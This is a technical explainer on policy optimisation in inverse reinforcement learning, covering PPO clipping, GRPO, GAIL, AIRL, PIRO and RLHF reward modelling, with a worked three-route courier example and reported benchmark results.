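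The clip function replaces any ratio above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$, and any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a trip takes route A, which has an old probability of 0.333 and an advantage of 0.367. Raising the probability to 0.40 makes the ratio 1.2 and the term $1.2 \times 0.367 = 0.44$. Raising it to 0.50 makes the ratio 1.5 and the unclipped term 0.55, but the clipped term is still 0.44, and PPO uses the smaller of the two. Raising the probability beyond 0.40 in this round therefore doesn't increase what trips on A contribute to the objective.

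The minimum also makes the clip one-sided. If an earlier gradient step had mistakenly lowered A's probability to 0.20, the ratio would be 0.6 and the unclipped term, 0.22, would be the smaller one. That term still has a gradient, so the next step could correct the mistake.

The policy can move past the clip range within a round. Trips on A stop raising its probability at 0.40, but trips on B and C have negative advantages and keep lowering the probability of those routes until each reaches 0.267, a ratio of 0.8. The probability B and C lose has to go to A, which can end the round at about 0.47.

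Because the clip removes most of the incentive for large moves, PPO can make several passes over each batch before collecting a new one. The first gradient step is an ordinary policy-gradient step, since every ratio is then exactly 1. Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. The surrogate with no limit scored −0.39 because it did very badly on one task. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty scored 0.74. The exact clip setting mattered less than having a clip, since settings of 0.1 and 0.3 still scored 0.76 and 0.70.

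The "old" policy in these formulas is the one that produced the latest batch. It differs from the reference policy in RLHF, which stays fixed throughout training and is used to compute a separate KL penalty.

### Why the method suits IRL

Inside IRL, a round of PPO starts by running the current policy and scoring every step with the current reward network. The learner then estimates advantages and updates the policy and the value network over a few passes through the trajectories. It can reuse the same trajectories for the next reward update, because the reward gradient from the previous section also needs samples from the current policy.

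The policy update needs no model of the environment because the transition probabilities drop out of the gradient. Finn and colleagues' optimiser did need one. Ho and Ermon (2016) point out in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that using a model saves samples but works only where simple local models approximate the environment well.

The reward also enters the gradient as a number multiplying $\nabla \log \pi$, so the learner never has to differentiate the reward with respect to the action. This is convenient for robots and essential for language models, whose actions are discrete tokens that cannot change by a small amount.

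The fit with the maximum-entropy objective is good but takes some care. The reward gradient needs samples from the maximum-entropy distribution, $\exp(R_\theta(\tau))/Z(\theta)$. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that bringing the policy as close as possible to this distribution, in KL divergence, means maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\phi}\Big[\sum_t r_\theta(s_t,a_t) - \log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

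The second term gives the policy a higher reward for unlikely actions, so it rewards entropy. For the courier's rewards of 0.367, −0.133 and −0.233, the best policy under this objective splits trips 46/28/26. At that split, reward minus log-probability is about 1.13 for every route, so all the advantages are zero and training stops. Without the entropy term, PPO would keep updating the policy until it always took A. The next reward update would then lower A's reward because the policy overuses A, even though the courier takes A more often than the reward implied.

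PPO normally includes an entropy bonus to encourage exploration, but this is not quite the same as subtracting the log-probability from the reward. The bonus spreads out the policy's choices in each state it visits, but gives no credit to an action for leading to a state with more good options. In Ziebart and colleagues' three-path example, the bonus therefore leads to the 50/25/25 split, while subtracting the log-probability gives the even split. Many implementations don't attempt the subtraction. Ho and Ermon switched the entropy term off for all but one of their tasks, and the policies still imitated well. An inaccurate entropy term is probably a bigger problem for someone who wants to interpret the reward than for someone who only wants the behaviour.

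Small steps also keep the policy from overfitting to a poor early reward, as in Finn and colleagues' method. The next batch of samples comes from nearby, so the next reward update can correct errors there before the policy has gone far. Another reason for limiting the step, according to Ho and Ermon, is that their gradient estimates were noisy enough to make training diverge.

### PPO is optional

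None of these arguments is specific to PPO. GAIL and AIRL, the two best-known algorithms that alternate between training the reward and training the policy, both originally used TRPO. Ho and Ermon published GAIL a year before PPO existed. Fu and colleagues allowed "any policy optimization method" in AIRL, and in a task with 16 states they used the exact soft recursion instead of TRPO.

The main argument against PPO is that it discards each batch of data after a few passes, because the ratio $\rho_t$ is reliable only for samples from a recent policy. Off-policy algorithms such as soft actor-critic keep all past experience in a buffer and reuse it. In the large comparison in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk et al., 2021), they needed far fewer environment steps. This difference matters much more on a physical robot than in a fast simulator.

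An off-policy learner can also put the demonstrations in its replay buffer, so that it learns about valuable states before it can reach them. The evidence that this helps is mixed. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) reports much faster learning on simulated robots from doing this and also using the demonstrator's next action to estimate values. Orsini and colleagues found only very small gains from replaying demonstrations, and on a humanoid task, replaying even one demonstrated step for every 256 of the learner's own steps made performance worse. They suspect that the reward network overfits to the demonstrations and scores them too highly.

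For language models, the usual choice is now a relative of PPO called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning in 2024. It keeps the clipped ratio but drops the value network, which for a large model saves a great deal of memory. The policy writes $G$ responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward compared with the group's:

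$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If four responses score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a good step in a low-scoring response becomes less likely along with the rest.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which removes the scale of the reward, so doubling every score leaves the advantages unchanged. In maximum-entropy IRL, that scale reflects how consistent the demonstrator is, and a GRPO learner recovers it only if another part of its objective, such as an entropy term, depends on the size of the reward.

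In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) alternate between updating a reward network and updating the language model with GRPO and PPO's clipped loss. Lambert describes a variant of this clipping, CISPO, that limits each token's weight without ever cutting off its gradient, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes removing clipping altogether.

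### The cost of the inner loop

Training the policy is usually the more resource-intensive half of IRL, whichever algorithm is used. Ho and Ermon reduced the work by taking a single TRPO step after each reward update. Even so, their learner needed about as many environment samples as TRPO had needed to train the demonstrator from the true reward. The demonstrations therefore replaced a hand-written reward without reducing the number of samples.

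Orsini and colleagues found that starting from a behavioural clone brought little overall gain in most environments, although earlier researchers had expected it to help. The cloned policy usually got worse early in training because the first updates relied on untrained reward and value networks.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) argue in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that running RL inside IRL turns the fairly easy problem of imitation into a series of hard exploration problems. Suppose the courier must pass 20 junctions with three exits each, and only one sequence of turns reaches the customer. A learner that starts from the depot and gets no reward until it arrives may have to try a large share of the $3^{20}$ routes, about 3.5 billion. Swamy and colleagues prove that the number of interactions standard IRL needs can grow exponentially in this way.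 The demonstrations already show which junctions lie on a good route, but the learner doesn't use them to decide where to practise.

Their remedy is to start the learner from demonstrated states. In one version, the learner begins at the last demonstrated junction and learns which exit to take there. It then moves back one junction, tries each exit, and follows the policy it has already learned to the end. The courier therefore has 20 problems to solve, with three options each. In another version, the learner starts from a random point in a demonstration, takes a random action, and follows its current policy from there, which trains one policy for all steps. In both versions, the number of interactions per round grows only polynomially with the length of the task.

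Resetting the learner to states from the demonstrations can let errors compound. The learner practises where the demonstrator went, so a slip at the task's real start can take it somewhere unfamiliar. In the worst case, the loss grows with the square of the task length, as it does for cloning. Resets still have an advantage over cloning, because the learner sees the consequences of its own later mistakes. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a corridor with three rows, where the demonstrator walks down the middle and only the bottom row is bad. A clone also walks down the middle, but a learner trained with resets can move to the top row first if it tends to slip downwards at the next step, so the slip doesn't take it to the bottom row.

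To limit compounding errors, "Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning" starts half of the training runs from demonstrated states and the rest from the usual starting states. The experiments used simulated walking robots, with 25 demonstrations per task, and mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross. The mixed approach found good policies significantly faster than a strong version of GAIL on four of five tasks. It worked best for walking, but in the mazes, where exploration is hardest, it was better to start every run from a demonstrated state. The title somewhat oversells the result, since these resets remove much of the exploration but the tested versions still update the policy with standard reinforcement learning algorithms (soft actor-critic and TD3+BC, both off-policy).

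PPO could use the same resets, because nothing in its objective requires trajectories to begin at the usual start. A simulator can start a robot in mid-stride, but this usually can't be done with a physical robot. When resets aren't possible, *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests making the learner's value estimates pessimistic in states away from the demonstrator's, so that the learner doesn't use samples finding out that those states are bad. Resetting is easy with a language model writing plain text, because the engineer can supply the first half of a demonstrated response and let the model continue from there.

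## The alternating loop of discriminator and policy: GAIL and AIRL

PPO needs a reward for every step the policy takes. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) and AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) both get it from a discriminator. This classifier takes a state and an action and outputs $D(s,a)$, the estimated probability that the pair came from the demonstrator rather than the current policy. Actions that resemble the demonstrator's get a higher reward. As the policy improves, its actions become harder to tell from the demonstrator's, so both methods keep retraining the discriminator.

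### One round of training

With PPO as the policy optimiser, both algorithms repeat the same steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Mix them with an equal number of demonstrated steps and train the discriminator on the mixture, raising $\log D$ on the demonstrator's steps and $\log(1-D)$ on the policy's.
3. Turn the discriminator's output into a reward for each recorded step. GAIL uses $-\log(1-D)$ and AIRL uses $\log D - \log(1-D)$.
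4. Estimate advantages from these rewards and make a few PPO passes over the batch.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new policy.

The loop also works on text, with the prompt and response in place of states and actions. In the open-source library described in *IMITATION* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022), GAIL and AIRL share most of their training code and differ only in the discriminator.

The alternating loop comes from generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One network, the generator, produces images, and a second, the discriminator, classifies images as generated or real. The generator learns from gradients backpropagated through the discriminator. In GAIL, as Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) explain in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, the policy instead receives a reward for confusing the discriminator, and a reinforcement learning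 algorithm trains the policy to maximise that reward.

### The objective behind GAIL

Ho and Ermon first asked what policy we get if we run IRL to completion and then train on the inferred reward. Their answer uses the occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, how often policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. In maximum-entropy IRL, the reward weights are multipliers that force the policy's average features to match the demonstrator's. If the reward can be any function, every state-action pair has its own multiplier, and the resulting policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure.

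Exact matching is a bad goal when demonstrations are few. Most state-action pairs in a large environment never appear in the recordings, and an exact match would forbid the policy from ever visiting them. Ho and Ermon therefore penalise mismatches without ruling them out. Their choice of penalty leads to the objective

$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log(1 - D(s,a))\big] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

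where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy, $H$ is the causal entropy and $\lambda$ sets how much entropy counts. (Ho and Ermon use $D$ for the probability that a pair came from the policy. The formula swaps the labels to agree with AIRL's.)

For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

Substituting this into the objective turns the first two terms into the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, plus a constant. This divergence is the sum of each distribution's KL divergence from their average. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1.39 for distributions with no overlap. For the courier's 70/20/10 split and a policy that takes each route a third of the time, it is 0.15. The policy is trained to reduce this divergence.

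### Why GAIL leaves no reward function behind

Once the policy matches the demonstrator, $\rho_\pi$ equals $\rho_E$ and the ideal discriminator outputs one half for everything. GAIL's reward is then $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$ for every action, so all advantages are zero and training stops, as it should. But this final discriminator reveals nothing about what the courier wants, because a constant reward is no more informative than a reward of zero.

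Keeping an earlier discriminator doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the policy overshoots and takes routes A, B and C 90, 5 and 5 per cent of the time. The ideal discriminator then gives A only $0.7/(0.7+0.9) = 0.44$, while B gets 0.80 and C gets 0.67. Route A has the lowest reward even though it is the courier's favourite. Because the discriminator measures how the courier differs from one particular policy, it helps correct that policy but is misleading for anything else. GAIL is best thought of as an imitation algorithm with the structure of IRL.

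### AIRL's discriminator

Fu and colleagues separate the lasting information from the temporary comparison by writing the policy's own probability into the discriminator:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Only $f$ is a trainable network here. The learner already knows $\pi(a \mid s)$, since it can compute the probability that its current policy gives to any action. Subtracting $D$ from 1 leaves

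$$1 - D(s,a) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

The two fractions have the same denominator, so it cancels when we divide one by the other, and taking logarithms gives AIRL's reward:

$$\log D(s,a) - \log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Summing the right-hand side over a trajectory and averaging over the policy's samples gives the maximum-entropy policy objective, with $f$ as the reward. The policy step is therefore the one that maximum-entropy IRL requires, and it already includes the entropy term that many GAIL implementations omit.

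The discriminator step also has a counterpart in maximum-entropy IRL. The gradient of the classification objective with respect to the parameters of $f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\nabla f\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{\exp f}{\tfrac12 \exp f + \tfrac12 \pi}\,\nabla f\right]$$

where $\mu$ is an equal mixture of demonstrations and policy samples. This is again a difference between two averages, and the fraction is an importance weight like the ones in Finn and colleagues' sampler. Fu and colleagues show that it equals the maximum-likelihood gradient when the policy is optimal for the current $f$. Before then it is an approximation, and nothing guarantees that it is a good one early in training.

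Finn, Christiano and colleagues had proposed this discriminator for whole trajectories in 2016 but did not test it. When Fu and colleagues tested it, it failed on every task except a pendulum, because a classifier of whole trajectories easily overfits and gives the policy little to learn from. On a simulated running robot it scored −671, well below the 988 of a random policy. Applying the discriminator to single state-action pairs made the method practical.

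### The three routes again

Suppose the policy starts by taking each route a third of the time, and the discriminator is ideal in every round. For route A it outputs $0.7/(0.7 + 0.333) = 0.677$, so the reward is $\ln(0.677/0.323) = 0.742$. Adding back the log-probability of the action gives $f = 0.742 + \ln 0.333 = \ln 0.7$. The second row of the table uses the PPO update from earlier, in which a clip of 0.2 lets the policy move to about 47/27/27 in one round.

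| Policy's shares (A, B, C) | $D$ | Reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.677, 0.375, 0.231 | 0.742, −0.511, −1.204 | ln 0.7, ln 0.2, ln 0.1 |
| 0.467, 0.267, 0.267 | 0.600, 0.429, 0.273 | 0.405, −0.288, −0.981 | ln 0.7, ln 0.2, ln 0.1 |
| 0.700, 0.200, 0.100 | 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 | 0, 0, 0 | ln 0.7, ln 0.2, ln 0.1 |

The first three columns depend on the policy, but $f$ doesn't. Up to a constant, $f$ is also the reward from the exact maximum-entropy calculation for the courier, though AIRL learns this reward without computing the partition function. The exact calculation gave 1.066, −0.187 and −0.880, and subtracting 1.42 (the logarithm of the partition function) from each gives ln 0.7, ln 0.2 and ln 0.1.

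Small policy steps matter here because the learner computes the rewards only once per round, with $\log \pi$ frozen at its old value. A policy that fully maximised the rewards in the first row would always take A, but a clipped PPO update moves only part of the way towards that policy before the learner recomputes the rewards in the next round.

In tasks with many steps, $f$ is less steady because its ideal value depends on which states the policy visits. That value is $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$ plus the logarithm of the ratio of the demonstrator's visit frequency in state $s$ to the policy's. The second term raises the reward in states the policy visits less often than the demonstrator does, and it shrinks to zero as the two frequencies converge.

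The final reward function, $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, is slightly disappointing because it is the demonstrator's advantage. It favours the demonstrator's actions in the environment where the demonstrations took place, and a perfect behavioural clone would give the same values. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ further, into a reward and a shaping term, for cases where the reward has to work in a changed environment. For plain imitation, the loop improves on cloning by training the policy in the states it reaches.

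### Rewards that depend on how long an episode lasts

The three-route example has only one decision per trip, so it doesn't show a flaw in these rewards. GAIL's $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, so every extra step adds reward, while the reward is zero after an episode ends. The policy can therefore increase its total reward by making the episode last longer than it needs to.

Kostrikov and colleagues show this with three states, which could be a depot, a junction and a customer. The demonstrator goes straight from depot to junction to customer. The policy turns back once at the junction, so it makes the first move twice. That move makes up half of the demonstrator's steps and half of the policy's, so the ideal discriminator gives it 0.5. It gives the final move two thirds and the turn back zero. The GAIL rewards for these moves are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total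 reward is 1.78 for the direct trip and 2.44 for the detour, so PPO would reinforce the detour over the direct trip.

A reward of $\log D$ is always negative and has the opposite flaw, since the policy can avoid further negative rewards by ending the episode. AIRL's reward can have either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily recognises the policy's samples, so most rewards are negative and the policy may learn to end episodes quickly before it learns to imitate.

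Kostrikov and colleagues address this problem by treating the end of an episode as a separate state, called an absorbing state, which the learner enters and never leaves. This state appears in both the demonstrator's and the learner's data, so the discriminator can assign it a reward, whereas earlier implementations used zero by default. If the demonstrator finishes promptly, the learner is then rewarded for doing the same.

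The effect is large enough to distort benchmarks. In five of the ten tasks that Orsini and colleagues studied, longer episodes are associated with better behaviour, because the episode ends when the robot falls over or drops a pen. On these tasks, $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the other rewards, but its lead vanished when absorbing states were added. Much of the apparent imitation therefore came from a bonus for keeping the episode going. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, note that in some environments even a constant reward can beat one of the biased forms.

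### How well the two algorithms imitate

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrators they had trained with TRPO on the true reward. GAIL reached at least 70 per cent of the demonstrator's performance at almost every dataset size. On the hardest task, a walking humanoid, GAIL matched the demonstrator at every dataset size, while cloning never got above 60 per cent of the demonstrator's performance. On a simple reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

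The positive reward probably helped produce these results, because several of the tasks involved walking robots and rewarded staying upright. The demonstrations were also thinned, typically to one step in twenty, to make the problem harder. Kostrikov and colleagues report that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it gets the full trajectories.

Fu and colleagues compared AIRL with GAIL on four tasks, giving each algorithm 50 demonstrations and averaging over five runs. Both algorithms used TRPO. Gleave and colleagues later tested their library's versions of the two algorithms on five tasks, also with five runs each, and fixed the length of every episode so that a policy could not benefit from staying upright.

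| Study and task | Random policy | GAIL | AIRL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, Pendulum | −654.5 | −226.0 | −204.7 | −179.6 |
| Fu and colleagues, Ant | −108.1 | 1358.7 | 1238.6 | 1537.9 |
| Fu and colleagues, Swimmer | −11.5 | 140.2 | 139.1 | 141.1 |
| Fu and colleagues, Half-Cheetah | 988.4 | 1642.8 | 1839.8 | 1811.2 |
| Gleave and colleagues, Ant | −356 | 2126 | −110 | 2408 |
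| Gleave and colleagues, Half-Cheetah | −272 | 3010 | 3444 | 3465 |
| Gleave and colleagues, Hopper | −60 | 2671 | 2675 | 2631 |
| Gleave and colleagues, Swimmer | 1 | 294 | 276 | 298 |
| Gleave and colleagues, Walker | −22 | 2643 | 722 | 2673 |

Fu and colleagues found a negligible difference in performance between GAIL and AIRL, though there was little room for one. The result still counted against Ho and Ermon's belief that inferring a reward is a slow, indirect way to learn a policy.

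AIRL does worse in the library's results. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it scored −110, not far above a random policy, while GAIL nearly matched the demonstrator's score. Gleave and colleagues point out that Fu and colleagues had used a custom version of Ant, and that AIRL was not originally tested on Walker.

AIRL's score of −110 on Ant doesn't show that it can't learn the task. In imitation's *Benchmark Summary*, which uses newer versions of the environments and ten runs, AIRL scores 2486 on Ant and closes 98 per cent of the gap between random and demonstrator. But on Half-Cheetah it closes only 63 per cent, compared with 99 per cent when calculated from the 2022 scores. The more worrying finding is that AIRL fails on different tasks in different versions of the same library.

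In 2022, behavioural cloning closed more than 80 per cent of the gap on all five of the library's tasks, without interacting with the environment.

Arulkumaran and Lillrank's comparison is the closest match to IRL with PPO, since they trained every method except cloning with PPO and gave each the same tuning budget. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the demonstrations averaged 1078, cloning 1006, AIRL 445 and GAIL 13. On Half-Cheetah, the demonstrations averaged 787, cloning 509, AIRL 24 and GAIL −863. The best method overall had no discriminator and scored each step by a fixed measure of its similarity to the demonstrations and to the policy's own samples. Arulkumaran and Lillrank recommend trying non-adversarial methods first. Part of the shortfall is due to PPO, which reached only 536 on Walker even with the true reward, against 1107 for the demonstrations.

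### What half a million training runs found

When results vary this much, a comparison at one setting is weak evidence. Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 policies with 11 demonstrations per task, randomly varying more than 50 design choices. They scored each run by its average performance throughout training, so runs that learned quickly scored higher.

In these runs, PPO needed far more samples than off-policy algorithms did. Kostrikov and colleagues reported that GAIL could need 25 million environment steps with TRPO, and that PPO cut this to about 10 million in one of their comparisons. Their own off-policy algorithm needed, on average, about a tenth as many steps as earlier methods.

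AIRL's discriminator doesn't combine well with off-policy learning. Adding $\log \pi$ to the discriminator hurt performance in Orsini and colleagues' experiments, mainly because it worked badly with soft actor-critic. A likely reason is that soft actor-critic's replay buffer holds actions from many old policies, while the discriminator's formula uses the current policy's probability. PPO avoids this mismatch by training on fresh samples, although discarding the old ones is wasteful.

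The discriminator can also learn too fast. If it separates the two sets of samples almost perfectly, it has probably overfitted to details of the few demonstrations, and small improvements in the policy make no difference to the reward. Without regularisation, the discriminator's best learning rate was $10^{-6}$, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. Standard regularisers made the results much less sensitive to the discriminator's learning rate. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did nearly as well as techniques designed for adversarial training, and the four easiest tasks needed no regulariser at all.

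The method of rescaling observations before they enter the networks often mattered more than the form of the reward or the reinforcement learning algorithm. I expect many published differences between GAIL and AIRL to be smaller than the differences such details cause.

### Demonstrations from people

Nearly all of these results come from synthetic demonstrations, which are generated by policies trained with reinforcement learning. Orsini and colleagues also used recordings of people operating a simulated five-fingered hand to open a door and hammer in a nail. GAIL's $-\log(1-D)$ reward was best with these human demonstrations, whereas AIRL's reward was best with synthetic ones.

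Their explanation is that, with an ideal discriminator and episodes of equal length, AIRL's reward minimises the KL divergence of the policy from the demonstrator, which is infinite if the policy ever does something the demonstrator never does. GAIL's reward minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is always finite. The human demonstrators paused to think and stopped when they judged the task done, while the robot's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so an exact match was probably impossible and an unlimited penalty for mismatches did harm.

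Human data also needed smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and more regularisation, and the discriminator did better when it was given states without actions. Two tasks are too few to settle which reward is better for human data, but the results cast doubt on choosing an algorithm by its scores with synthetic demonstrators.

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, warns that when recordings come from several people, GAIL may average over their different strategies and produce behaviour that no demonstrator would show. The courier's full 70/20/10 split minimises GAIL's objective, but a policy network that outputs one bell curve over steering angles can't represent "left or right, never straight on". *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that both GAIL and AIRL assume expert demonstrations and have no way to handle a mixture of good and bad demonstrators.

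### Searching for a better reward formula

Later researchers have kept the loop and tried to make it steadier. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, changed only step 3, the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. They had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, propose 200 formulas over three hours, trained a policy with PPO on each, and kept those whose behaviour came closest to the demonstrator's. With $x = \log D - \log(1-D)$, the winner was

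$$r(x) = \tfrac12\,\text{sigmoid}(x)\,\big[\tanh(x) + 1\big]$$

This reward lies between 0 and 1 and is close to zero for actions that the discriminator classifies with high confidence as the policy's. In the first round of the three-route example, it gives A, B and C rewards of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.02, compared with 1.13, 0.47 and 0.26 under GAIL. Chirra and colleagues think that GAIL's higher rewards for poor actions add noise, and that this is why its policies stay more random during training.

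Over 16 runs per task, the new formula clearly beat GAIL, AIRL and two other rewards on simple video games that were not used in the search. On simulated robots, its mean score was significantly higher than theirs, though its median was slightly below AIRL's. Its lead over GAIL depends on the discriminator's regulariser. On the video games, it beat GAIL under three of five options and did slightly worse than GAIL with no regulariser. The formula has no theoretical guarantee, and it becomes constant once the policy matches the demonstrator, so it doesn't give GAIL a reusable reward.

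### Limiting the reward's step

PPO limits how far the policy moves in a round, but GAIL and AIRL do not limit how far the reward moves. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) adds a limit on the reward. Its method, PIRO, has no discriminator and returns to maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations, $\ell(\theta)$, while penalising changes in the reward network's outputs.

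The theory follows the pattern of TRPO. Let $\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)$ be an estimate of the likelihood that keeps the old policy fixed while the reward changes. Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\ell(\theta_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; \ell_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{new}}) - C\,\max_{s,a}\big|r_{\text{new}}(s,a) - r_{\text{old}}(s,a)\big|$$

where $C$ depends on the discount factor, the number of actions and the largest possible reward. The two sides are equal when the reward doesn't change. If the learner chooses the new reward to maximise the right-hand side, and finds the exact optimal policy after every update, the likelihood of the demonstrations can therefore never fall. Chen and colleagues describe this as the first formal guarantee of stability in IRL.

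The guarantee is weak because $C$ can be very large. With a discount factor of 0.99, three actions and rewards no larger than 1, $C$ is about 1.9 billion. A policy's discounted visits add up to 100, so changing every reward by at most $\varepsilon$ can raise $\ell_{\text{old}}$ by at most $200\varepsilon$, while the penalty can reach 1.9 billion times $\varepsilon$. The right-hand side is then highest when the reward stays the same, which satisfies the guarantee without improving the likelihood. TRPO's bound avoids this problem because its penalty, a KL divergence, shrinks faster than the expected gain as the step gets smaller. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ is often too large, and in a footnote they set aside the case where the bound peaks at the old reward.

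The practical algorithm replaces $C$ with a coefficient that rises when the reward has changed by more than a target amount and falls when it has changed by less. Each iteration trains the policy with several rounds of soft actor-critic, not PPO, and then takes several gradient steps on the reward. As with TRPO and PPO, the proof doesn't cover the version used in practice.

That version performs well. Chen and colleagues gave each method a single demonstrated trajectory on most tasks and averaged the results over five runs. The table includes ML-IRL, an earlier method that also maximises the likelihood but doesn't limit the change in reward.

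| Task | GAIL | AIRL | ML-IRL | PIRO | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 997 | 991 | 5383 | 5967 | 5926 |
| Humanoid | 508 | 281 | 5573 | 5955 | 5501 |
| Walker | 4158 | 73 | 4795 | 5644 | 5525 |
| Hopper | 3536 | 14 | 3316 | 3362 | 3633 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1299 | 2251 | 11873 | 12587 | 12266 |

ML-IRL had already achieved most of the improvement over GAIL and AIRL, and on these five tasks the limit on the reward adds between 1 and 18 per cent. The limit seems to matter more in mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross. In the largest maze, PIRO scored 8.8, compared with 0.3 for ML-IRL and 11.5 for the demonstrator. The low scores for GAIL and AIRL call for some caution, because Chen and colleagues mostly kept the baselines' original settings, and Orsini and colleagues' experiments show that these algorithms depend heavily on tuning.

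PIRO is also slower per iteration, taking 96 to 178 seconds compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL, although Chen and colleagues report that it makes up the time by converging in fewer iterations. It still needs a stable policy optimiser, because a slowly changing reward helps little if the policy can't keep up with it.

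## How RLHF learns a reward from comparisons

In GAIL, AIRL and PIRO, the reward changes while the policy trains. In the usual form of RLHF, engineers fit the reward first and then train the policy on it with PPO. They can do this because every comparison includes a worse output as well as a better one. In IRL, the current policy has to supply the behaviour that the reward should score lower than the demonstrations.

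### From choices to scores

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the pipeline that became standard for language models:

1. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and engineers fine-tune a pretrained model on them (SFT).
2. The fine-tuned model writes several responses to each prompt in a larger set.
3. People judge which responses are better.
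4. Engineers fit a reward model to these choices.
5. PPO trains the fine-tuned model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point.

The reward model in this pipeline starts as the fine-tuned language model without its last layer, and it outputs a single number $r_\theta(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. To connect these scores with people's choices, engineers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ as

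$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores predict a coin toss, and a lead of one unit predicts a 73 per cent chance of winning. Chess players' Elo ratings work in the same way. The training loss is the negative log-likelihood of the choices that people made:

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

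In the three-route example, IRL inferred rewards of 1.066, −0.187 and −0.880 for routes A, B and C from the courier's trips. If a dispatcher's choices follow the same rewards, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the dispatcher will choose A over B 77.8 per cent of the time and A over C 87.5 per cent. A real dispatcher may well be more consistent. If A beats B in 95 of 100 comparisons, the fitted reward difference is $\ln 19 = 2.94$, compared with 1.25 from the demonstrations. This difference measures how reliably people pick the better option rather than how much better it is, so a small improvement that everybody notices gets a large difference.

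For a single comparison, gradient descent on this loss changes the parameters in the direction

$$(1 - p)\,\big(\nabla r_\theta(x,y_w) - \nabla r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. With the rewards above, a dispatcher who picks A over B produces an update of weight 0.222, and one who picks B produces an update of weight 0.778 in the opposite direction. As in maximum-entropy IRL, the update raises one score and lowers another. But the probability of a choice between two outputs involves only those two outputs, so there is no partition function over all possible trajectories and no planning problem to solve. Fitting the reward is ordinary supervised learning.

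Adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged here too. Before running PPO, Ouyang and colleagues chose the constant so that the human-written demonstrations had an average score of zero.

### PPO and the KL penalty

The policy then maximises its average score minus a charge for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model:

$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\phi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

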